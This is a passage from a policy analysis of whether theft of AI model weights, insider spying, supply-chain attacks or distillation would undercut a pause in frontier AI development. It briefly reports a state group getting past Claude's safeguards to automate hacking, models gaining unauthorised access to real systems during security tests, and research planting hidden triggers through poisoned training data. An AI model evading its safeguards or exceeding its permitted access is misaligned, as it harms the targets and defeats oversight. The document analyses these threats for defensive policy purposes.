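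By RAND's definitions, a company at SL3 should expect a leading state to succeed in many of its routine operations and nearly all of its top-priority ones. Premise 1 is therefore close to true of private AI companies in December 2026. Only the experts who thought SL3 was enough against every attacker would disagree.

### Hacking with AI

AI has changed how attackers work since RAND did its interviews. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI agents against about 30 organisations worldwide, and the AI handled 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, according to NDTV. The group got past the safety controls on Anthropic's Claude and had it pick targets, scan their systems and look for weaknesses. Lohn considers the methods unremarkable because the hackers used the same tools as everyone else, although AI could try a great many approaches.

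Such methods spread quickly. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) found them among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download free software that does much of the same job.

AI has also made zero-days easier to find. In testing, Mythos Preview found thousands of them, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this; the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. Fortune (2026) describes research by the security firm AISLE suggesting that smaller, openly available models can find several of the same flaws.

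AI makes the levels in RAND's scale of attackers less distinct. A large stock of zero-days used to help set top states apart, and RAND assumed that skilled people would do the work when it set each level's budget and head count. If AI does most of that work, an operation with an OC3 budget may be able to do some of what RAND expected only of OC4. Top states gain fewer new abilities because they already had such tools, but Lohn thinks AI could greatly increase the number of targets they can attack.

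He also thinks AI attackers threaten layered defence, in which companies stack imperfect barriers in the hope that an intruder who gets past one will be stopped by the next. An AI that keeps probing and learns from its failed attempts where the weaknesses are can eventually find a way through every barrier.

Defenders can use AI too, and it could reduce the carelessness that is a large part of their problem. It could search a network for default passwords and unencrypted files and walk staff through fixing them. It can also write repairs for software flaws, but installing the repairs is slow because some machines can't easily restart and a bad update can crash them. Meanwhile, attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Lohn concluded in April 2026 that it was not yet clear whether attackers or defenders would gain the advantage,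 and that the boost to China's hacking was still "more hypothetical than realized".

The balance would probably shift against a paused company over time. At the start, it would have some of the best bug-finding models in the world and could use them on its own systems before anyone else had models as good. It would also have spare engineers to install the fixes. But Lohn, too, puts Chinese models about half a year behind. If a rival kept working, after six months or so its hackers would have tools as good as those the company had used to check its defences, and any holes the company had not closed would be easier to find.

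### No confirmed theft of weights by a state

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a leading AI model, though one might expect a theft by now if premise 1 is nearly true of today's labs. The closest thing is a warning that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued in September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying the abilities of American models on a large scale through distillation, which does not involve taking the weights.

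The lack of publicly reported thefts is weak evidence that the weights are safe. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Ladish similarly says that most of the targets listed in leaked NSA files never appeared in a public report of a break-in. Suppose someone starts out thinking that there is a 50 percent chance that a state has stolen a leading lab's weights, and that 90 percent of such thefts would stay secret. Hearing of no theft should lower their estimate of the chance of theft only to about 47 percent. If half of such thefts became public, it should fall to about 33 percent.

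The distillation campaigns suggest that these six Chinese companies did not have the latest American weights, because a company with a rival's weights would have much less need to distil that rival's model. An intelligence service might still have the weights and be keeping them secret, perhaps to use for hacking, since giving them to a company that sells a chatbot could reveal that it had them.

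It is also possible that no state has tried very hard. Lohn told the commission that until recently China had limited reasons to steal AI, because it blocks American models at home, worries about depending on foreign technology and has competed mainly by spreading cheap models that are good enough. He thinks this is changing. The best models now give an advantage in hacking, and since Mythos was not on general sale, China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. Anthropic also held a list of thousands of unrepaired flaws, which would be worth stealing in itself. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reported in September that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, had named Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to attack computer systems. If the top-priority operations are only now beginning,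 the clean record so far is very weak evidence of how the labs will cope with them.

A confirmed theft tomorrow would show only that a state can steal from a company at about SL3, which most experts already believe. Whether a state could steal from a company at SL4 or SL5 would remain as uncertain as before, because by Anthropic's account no leading developer has yet built defences at those levels.

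## Can insiders and suppliers ever be ruled out?

The second premise is that a state can reach an AI company's secrets through its employees and suppliers, however good the company's defences against hackers become. Firewalls, login systems and guarded doors keep out people who don't have permission, but an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service already has it. When she opens a confidential file for that service, the request looks the same in the company's records as one she makes for her job.

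The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and that companies should put a lot of effort into reducing it.

### How a state gets a person inside

RAND lists several ways a state could get an insider's help. Its first category, bribes and cooperation, covers employees who help for money and those who help because they want to. In extortion, the state threatens an employee, for example with exposing a secret or harming relatives within its reach. In candidate placement, the state gets its own person hired, which takes patience but means it doesn't have to win over a loyal employee.

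A state can also pressure the organisation itself. If a company has customers, offices or data centres in a country, that country's government can make the company's business there depend on cooperation. Companies also sometimes give access to outsiders, perhaps research partners or inspectors, without knowing who else they work for.

An insider can help an attacker without having access to the model's weights. Star researchers at AI companies are rich and would be expensive to bribe, but cleaners and technicians would be cheaper, and they can walk up to the researchers' desks. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Andreessen's remark about bribing the cleaners is therefore realistic as a way to get into a network, though the attacker would still have to get from the compromised device to the weights.

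### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023 he copied 1,255 internal documents, about 14,000 pages, according to government figures reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The trade secrets among them described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, but the documents did not include model weights.

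Google had better defences than most companies. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes guards, cameras, restricted floors, two-factor logins and a system that monitored certain transfers of data out of the network. The security team got an alert if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another. Google also automatically limited the network access of staff who travelled to China.

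According to prosecutors, Ding got around all this with ordinary office software. He copied text from Google's documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account on Google's cloud service. While he was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office so that he would appear to be at work. By then he had founded one Chinese start-up and been offered the job of chief technology officer at another, and he had not told Google about either.

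Google first noticed an upload in early December 2023, when Ding sent more files from China to a second account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later Google learned that he had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. It cut off his access, searched the history of his network activity and found the earlier uploads, the first of them 19 months old. The evidence had been in Google's records, but nobody had looked for it. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

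In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

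Ding received a prison sentence of a year less one day and was ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The sentencing guidelines had suggested six months at most. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

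A skeptic can argue that if a disorganised amateur could copy documents for a year, an insider with professional training would do better. That seems right for documents, but the case is weaker evidence about weights. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the files he took, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). A company has no reason to give that many people access to its weights, and terabytes of data are too large to paste into a notes application. The lawyers also said that Ding never used the files or passed them on.

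Smaller and more secretive employers have the same problem, even with staff who seem highly trustworthy. Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026) reports that Peter Williams, a former executive of the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. He had sold hacking tools to a Russian broker.

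### Spies at Los Alamos

Aschenbrenner and others hope that a government could protect AI better than a company can. The strongest evidence against relying on this is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. During the Second World War, the US Army ran the project's Los Alamos laboratory on an isolated plateau in New Mexico, fenced the site, investigated the staff and censored their mail. At least four people who worked there still gave secrets to the Soviet Union.

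The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who had become a British citizen. British officials cleared him, and the Americans accepted their judgement. Fuchs worked on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by crushing its core, and in June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the design. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who had joined the project as a teenager, approached the Soviets himself. David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied sketches of components. In 2019 the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified a fourth spy, the engineer Oscar Seborer.

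Fuchs and Hall spied mainly out of conviction. Security departments check for debts or unexplained wealth to find people who might take bribes, but such a check would probably have missed both men.

Leslie Groves, the general in charge, wanted each scientist to know only what his own task required. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on open discussion because he thought the work would suffer without it. Open discussion helped the project, but it also let Fuchs learn a good deal about problems outside his own. Brundage's worry that compartmentalization would slow AI research reflects the same dilemma.

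The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design, in August 1949, four years after the first American test. A US congressional committee concluded in 1951 that espionage had brought the Soviet programme forward by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without it by 1951 or 1952. That would mean espionage saved them roughly two or three years, although other estimates are closer to one. Even with stolen drawings, the Soviets had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium.

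Government control, even with wartime powers, did not keep spies out of Los Alamos. This is consistent with Aschenbrenner's more modest claim, since the expert he cites spoke of reducing the risk of theft. But it is evidence against the idea that nationalising the AI companies would eliminate that risk.

The thefts saved the Soviet Union time, though it still needed four years to produce a bomb. The American lead in AI is only about six months, so a theft that saved a rival even one year would more than cancel it. Stolen weights may also save more time than a stolen bomb design did, because weights are a finished product and a design still has to be built.

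### Hardware, software and contractors

A company can interview its employees, but it has much less control over the thousands of people who make its equipment. RAND divides attacks through suppliers into three groups: those that use the company's equipment and services, outside code in its software, or vendors who hold its information.

An attacker who alters a machine before delivery doesn't have to break into the data centre, because the customer will install it there. Many servers, for example, contain a management chip that lets technicians control them remotely, even when the main computer is switched off. Someone who has tampered with that chip can work beneath the operating system, where most security software can't detect them.

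*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how the United States could protect a government project to build superintelligence. Harris and Harris wrote it for Gladstone AI, an American firm that advises on AI and national security, after a year of research in which they interviewed more than 100 specialists and visited data centres with former special forces operators. They found that American data centres rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components, many of which China could use for spying or sabotage. Moving production to the United States would take years. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, which is a further vulnerability. They think precautions exist but involve hard trade-offs.

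Suppliers may be able to tamper with hardware without being able to steal the weights. A Chinese factory that makes part of a cooling system can probably arrange for it to fail, but the part may have no connection to the computers that hold the weights. Even a compromised server would have to send the weights past any limits the company puts on outgoing traffic. Tampered hardware is therefore a more obvious threat to a training run than to the secrecy of a very large file, and a company that has paused has no training run to sabotage.

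Harris and Harris go further and call all the leading American labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). They also relay a claim from anonymous people inside the labs that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Outsiders can't check this claim because the sources are unnamed and Harris and Harris don't identify a particular theft. If it is true, the public record is missing the most important facts about both premise 1 and premise 2.

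Attacks through software suppliers have done more proven damage. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. About 18,000 organisations had installed the update, including several US government agencies. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer investigating logins that took half a second too long found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool widely used on Linux systems. The contributor who added it had spent more than two years as a helpful volunteer. AI companies rely on a lot of free software like this, some of it maintained by one or two people whom nobody has vetted.

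Cloud providers are suppliers too. Harris and Harris mention that Chinese state hackers obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft that gave access to customers' data on Microsoft's servers. An AI company that rents its computers depends on the provider's security as well as its own.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that members of a private online forum got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model with the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor. They reportedly started using the model on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, and then used it regularly, though not for hacking. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the supplier's systems or affected its own core systems.

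The group used the model without authorisation but did not steal its weights, so it had nothing left to run once Anthropic closed the account. The incident shows that a company can announce strict limits on access to a model and lose control of that access within a day, but it doesn't show that the contractor could have reached the weights.

A supplier can also cause a security failure by accident. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models should not have been able to reach the internet, but an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured.

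### Making the thief find accomplices

No employer can prove that all its staff are honest, so defenders try to limit what one dishonest person can do alone. They start by reducing the number of people who can copy the weights.

Most staff need only a model's answers, so a company can give them the copy-resistant interfaces that RAND recommends. The weights stay on guarded machines, which accept only requests from a fixed list that includes no command to return the weights. Staff can, for example, have a machine answer a prompt, run a test, or train a variant on given data, and it sends back the result.

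Some people need to move the file that holds the model's weights, for example to install the model in a new data centre. A company can require several people to approve each transfer. An engineer files a request stating which file should go where and why. Colleagues from another team check the request and sign it with their own security devices, and the machine that holds the weights does not send the file until it has enough valid signatures. The machine also records each request in a log that no single administrator can erase.

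Encryption can enforce the rule, so that it doesn't depend on company policy alone. The company encrypts the weights and divides the key into shares, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose any three of five people should be able to unlock the file. The key is the height at which a secret parabola crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person gets a different point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three people can work out the key. With only two points, the parabola could cross the axis at any height, so two people together learn nothing about the key.

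The table shows how much these measures could help, assuming that a state has a 1 percent chance of being able to recruit any given employee, independently of the others. It gives the chance that the company employs enough recruitable people to get the weights out.

| People with access | One person is enough | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

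If each employee has a 1 percent chance of being recruited, going from 100 people who can each act alone to 20 who must act in threes cuts the risk of theft from 63 percent to about one in a thousand. But nobody knows the real chance of recruitment, and the result is very sensitive to it. If a determined state could recruit one employee in ten, the company with 20 people and a three-person rule would still face a 32 percent risk.

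Recruits are not really independent of each other, either. A spy can point out colleagues who are in debt or unhappy, or help a friend get hired. Fuchs and Hall both worked at Los Alamos, and neither knew the other was a spy, but Moscow knew about both. If the laboratory had required two signatures to copy a document, their handlers might have been able to get both.

A thief may not need willing accomplices to get around a rule that several people must approve each request. People who approve dozens of requests a week stop reading them, so an insider can write one that looks routine. Hackers can steal an approver's credentials. Ding's colleague scanned Ding's badge for him, and a person willing to do that might also approve a file transfer as a favour. An engineer who can change the code of the approval system or its interface alone can bypass the rule, so changes to that code need several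 approvals too.

Companies can apply the same idea to suppliers. If data has to pass through two encryption devices from unrelated manufacturers, an attacker who has tampered with one still sees only scrambled data. This doesn't work for everything, since there are few alternatives to the leading AI chips.

### The price of these controls

Multi-person approval slows people down most when something breaks. If a service fails at three in the morning and two of the approvers are asleep, customers have to wait for a fix. Companies often keep an emergency override for this reason, and an insider would look for one that a single person can use.

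Restricted interfaces most hinder people who study or tune a model's internals. Engineers who make models run faster want to see how the numbers move through the chips. So do many safety researchers, who examine a model's internal activity to work out what it is doing. This is a problem for a pause meant to give those researchers time. An interface could let them run their analysis next to the weights and take away only the results, but someone would have to build it, and sufficiently detailed results can reveal parts of the model.

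In other respects, a pause makes the controls easier to apply. A company that isn't training or launching models has less reason to move weights around. It can give fewer people access, and approvers can carefully review the few requests they still get.

Vetting has a different drawback. Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of the researchers at leading American labs are Chinese nationals, and that China's government uses family, financial and other ties to turn people into sources. Many of the people who face this pressure have done nothing wrong. If the labs excluded Chinese nationals, they would suffer the loss of talent that Brundage warns about, and some of the excluded researchers would take what they remembered to Chinese competitors.

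Nationality is also a poor way to find spies. Hall, Greenglass and Seborer were all born in the United States, and Harris and Harris say that China recruits American citizens too. A rule that no single person can copy the weights applies to everyone, so it protects them without anyone having to guess who is loyal. It does little to protect research ideas, which employees carry in their heads.

Premise 2 is therefore true in the sense that no company can rule out a traitor or a tampered part. But the skeptic needs the stronger claim that the state gets in "whatever the company does", and the company decides how many people a thief would have to recruit. Each extra recruit is another chance to be caught. Suppose half of the employees a foreign service approaches would agree to help and the other half would report the approach. A service that needs one insider would have a one in two chance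 of avoiding a report, and one that needs three would have a one in eight chance.

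## Copying a model's abilities without taking its weights

Even if nobody ever copied an AI company's weights, a skeptic could still argue that a rival doesn't need them. The rival can train its own model on the answers the company sells to customers, or learn the ideas behind the company's model and build something similar. Neither involves moving a file of several terabytes, so many of the defences that protect weights do little against either method.

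### From bulk queries to a trained copy

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but a Chinese developer can get the access needed for distillation through resellers, which spread requests over large networks of fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

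The distiller then writes prompts that exercise a skill it wants to copy, such as data analysis, sends tens of thousands of variations and saves the answers. Answers that include the reasoning behind them are more useful, because a model trained on them can learn the method as well as the result. Many American developers hide their models' raw reasoning for this reason. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

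After discarding duplicates and poor answers, the distiller trains its own model (the "student") to imitate the American one (the "teacher"). The student reads a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the teacher wrote. A probability of 20 percent gives a penalty of 1.61, and a probability of 80 percent gives 0.22. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the penalty, and over billions of tokens its answers become more like the teacher's.

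A distiller can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts at hard problems, then train the student to reinforce whatever earned good grades. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that the grader must be very capable when the work is hard to check, as when a model converts a large program into another programming language.

Unlike a stolen file, the student has its own weights. It must be a fairly capable model to begin with, and it mostly learns the skills its developer chose to ask about.

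### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and censor-friendly replies to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, using software tools, computer vision |
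| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and using software tools |

Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses and other data attached to the requests. Some of the data led to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and some matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

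This evidence is strong if Anthropic describes it accurately. But the company summarized its records without publishing them, and in the same post it used the campaigns to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported. Two competitors reported similar activity that month. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and had found ways around its access restrictions. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but did not explicitly name the culprits.

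AI Newspaper Today's *Anthropic Accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax of Industrial-Scale Model Distillation* found no detailed public response from any of the three accused companies. The Chinese government responded only to a later accusation, which Chow (2026) reported in July in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. The White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, Claude Fable 5, which American officials said Moonshot had used to build Kimi K3.

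A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce replied that such accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). The spokesperson also mentioned how soon Chinese models follow American ones, presumably because a short gap leaves little time for distillation. But if MiniMax really switched targets within a day, a short gap may be enough. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some independent researchers also saw no evidence for the charge and pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations.

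In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI warned about six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies called distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy. They accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

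Some of the agencies' claims need qualifying. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled for R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 months after the first versions of both, so it could only have helped with later versions. The agencies also thought China's government probably knew about the campaigns, though SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the government had directed them. State direction hardly matters to the skeptic's case, because distillation takes only a competitor that can pay for a lot of accounts, while breaking into a well-defended company may take a determined state. Distillation may not even be a crime. Lohn told Congress's China commission that it was uncertain whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit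 it.

### How much the distillers gained

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the examples DeepSeek used to train R1 by imitation, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. It concludes that the amount would exceed R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three companies.

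That overstates it. A third of the total would be about 8 to 21 times the size of the R1 dataset, and the companies did not take equal shares. DeepSeek had about 1 percent of the exchanges. If these were of average length, it collected at most about 4 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset contains. On the same assumption, MiniMax collected at least 100 billion.

The number of tokens also doesn't show how much ability they added. A clean experiment would train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, but CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the models nor the data, and that doing this at full scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't answer the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science tests than on abstract puzzles, but that may be because coding and science skills are easier to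 distil, or because Chinese companies chose to work on the skills that make money.

CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market would not put this much effort into distillation unless it helped them. That is probably right, but it doesn't show whether distillation saves them three weeks or a year.

Some people think a student model can catch up with its teacher but never surpass it, a view Rowe describes in *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*. This is roughly true of pure imitation, but a real student also learns from its developer's own data and methods, from other teachers, and from graded practice. Kimi K3 beat the best American models in one set of coding tests. If Moonshot did distil Fable 5, then either the student surpassed its teacher at some tasks or Moonshot contributed a good deal itself.

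### Ideas that fit in a conversation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts on AI and security to study the theft of algorithmic insights. They identified 44 attack vectors, most of which also threaten weights. Six are specific to insights, including reading a researcher's screen over her shoulder, drawing her out in conversation, and getting information from former employees. The experts thought even amateurs could carry out some of the 44 attacks, for example by using exposed passwords or badly configured systems. They worried most about people, many of whom mean no harm but say too much at a conference or a party.

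A page of text takes up about three kilobytes. Kimi K3's weights, even heavily compressed, are more than 400 million times as large. Limits on outgoing data that would delay the theft of the weights by months would delay the theft of a page of notes by less than a second. A company can keep its weights behind an interface, but it can't hide its ideas from researchers that way, because they can't improve a method they don't know.

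RAND proposes dividing up the knowledge so that few people know all of it. The study sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match the five classes of attacker and build on the measures for protecting weights. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. At ISL3 a company also sorts its secrets by sensitivity and checks its suppliers. ISL4 and ISL5 add sealed facilities and travel restrictions, which RAND expects to disrupt work more than the equivalent protection for weights would.

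RAND still considers the problem "not intractable", because companies can take practical steps that substantially reduce the risk. This modest claim is easiest to believe at the lower security levels, which are not meant to stop states. Against a top-priority state operation, the skeptic has a better case that the theft of ideas can't be prevented than that the theft of weights can't.

But stolen ideas can lose their value quickly. RAND notes that some give their owner an advantage for only weeks before a rival finds them independently or something better replaces them, while others remain useful for years. The thief saves only the time it would have needed to develop the idea itself, and still needs chips to turn the idea into a model.

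### Which kinds of pause remain exposed

Distillation works only on a model that outsiders can query, so a company can prevent it by keeping the model entirely to itself. The model's weights and the ideas behind it would still need protection.

During a halt in training, distillers could still copy the existing models but would have no better ones to copy. *America First* suggested that the more Chinese companies depend on distillation, the more an American halt would slow them too. If they could keep up their pace without new American models, distillation adds little to the case against a pause. The skeptic can still reply that the existing models would help a rival close the current gap of about six months, and that its own research might then put it in the lead.

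A paused company could also be stricter about whom it serves. CNAS explains that a developer may see little or nothing of the requests customers make through a cloud provider, because providers such as Amazon promise to keep them private. If the company stopped selling through these providers and checked its remaining customers carefully, its models would be harder to distil, but it would lose revenue.

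The supply of new ideas to steal depends on whether research continues during a pause. If better algorithms keep halving the required computing power every eight months, six months of research by the whole field would reduce it by a factor of about 1.7. One company produces only part of that saving, and if it has halted its large training runs, it will also find it harder to learn which ideas work at full scale. Stopping research altogether would leave no new ideas to steal, but it wouldn't protect the ones the company's staff already know.

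| Kind of pause | Exposure to distillation | Ideas a thief could take |
|---|---|---|
| One company stops training but keeps selling and researching | Its existing models, plus competitors' newer ones | Old and new |
| One company stops selling, training and researching | Competitors' models only | Its old ideas, plus competitors' new ones |
| National halt in training, with models still on sale | Existing models, with no better ones to follow | Old ones, and new ones if research continues |
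| Verified international halt in training | Existing models, but using them to train a better one would break the agreement | The same, but a thief could not train a better model with them without cheating |
| Pacing, with a wait before a new model does AI research | Each new model, as soon as it goes on sale | Old and new |

Under pacing, a company can sell its new model during the waiting period, so a distiller could start collecting the model's answers on the first day to train a student model. The distiller could use the student for AI research as soon as it was ready, perhaps before the company was allowed to use the original that way. The company could prevent this by keeping the model off the market until the wait was over.

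## Does a pause hand the lead to the thief?

A rival state that copies a paused company's best model only catches up with that company. Whether it then takes the lead depends on how much computing power it has to run the model and how quickly it can build a better one during the pause.

### What a thief can do with the file

A thief could put the model to military use quickly. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, predicts that when a new model can find software flaws or coordinate drone swarms, the government that controls it can field that ability "in weeks, not years".

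Using a stolen model on a small scale takes little hardware. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3's weights, heavily compressed, take up 1.4 terabytes, so 18 H100s could hold them. Allowing for working memory, three standard eight-chip servers might be enough to run the model. A state's hackers could use those servers to search American software for flaws day and night.

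People who debate AI security online disagree about how much harm a small group could do with stolen model weights. Some argue that it couldn't do much, because serious harm would take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power, which is hard to use in secret. Others reply that some harms need very few chips. For example, a thief no longer needs the model once it has produced a recipe for a biological weapon.

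A thief can also train the model further. The original company has already paid for the most expensive stage of training, so the thief can go straight to removing the model's refusals or adding skills.

Stolen weights are also more useful for distillation than an account on the company's website. Someone who runs the model can see the probability it gave to every possible token, perhaps 60 percent to "reduce", 30 percent to "cut" and 10 percent to everything else, and can train a student model on all of those numbers, while a customer sees only the token the model chose. The company also can't ban the thief's account or hide the model's reasoning. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that Chinese developers could use distillation to move the abilities of stolen models into smaller, cheaper ones, and so get around American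 limits on chip sales. This would probably work up to a point, but Anthropic notes that distillation itself requires a minimum amount of computing power.

Of the uses a thief could make of a stolen model, AI research would affect the lead most directly. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. A thief who took one of these models would gain some of that speed. But research done by AI still requires experiments, as human research does, and experiments take chips. Anthropic therefore argues that better algorithms multiply computing power but can't replace it. The company wants tighter chip controls, which this argument supports, but the point about experiments is hard to dispute.

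### What the file leaves out

A thief gets the model as it was on the day of the theft. If the company keeps improving its models, the copy starts to fall behind immediately. During a pause, the copy stays as good as the company's best model, because the company is producing nothing newer. This is the main way a pause makes a successful theft more valuable.

The file also doesn't include the skill to improve the model. Lohn told Congress's China commission that blueprints are less useful to steal than the knowledge of how to turn them into a working system. His example is the extreme ultraviolet machine that prints the most advanced chips, which is hard to build even from stolen designs and takes engineers with decades of experience to keep running. A thief could run stolen weights without such experience, but would have to improve them without the training data, the records of failed experiments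 and the people who know why the company made the choices it did.

Chinese companies could make up for much of this, since even Anthropic calls their talent world-class. Lohn also expects know-how to become easier to steal, because companies are writing it down so that AI agents can use it.

A thief might not trust the model either. Lohn mentions research in which 250 training documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, and he thinks China's government may fear that foreign developers could set off a similar one. A state could still use a stolen model to look for software flaws, since its own experts can check the results. It would have more reason to hesitate before building the model into its weapons.

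### How many chips the rival has

Computing power is the most important thing a thief can't copy. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The imbalance is growing, and *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share at 78 percent for the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips, but many of them are weaker.

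Analysts usually measure a country's computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same amount. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares estimates for China that two colleagues made without sharing their numbers. One counted chips and got 2.7 million, and the other estimated how much work China's AI industry does and got 2.8 million. The chip count includes Western cloud computers that Chinese companies can use. OpenAI has about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI.

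Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. One takes the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales this up, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The other takes the number of sellers in China's grey market, where reporters found roughly 70 to 100, and multiplies it by their likely sales. The results, about 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close given that both methods depend on guesses about hidden trade.

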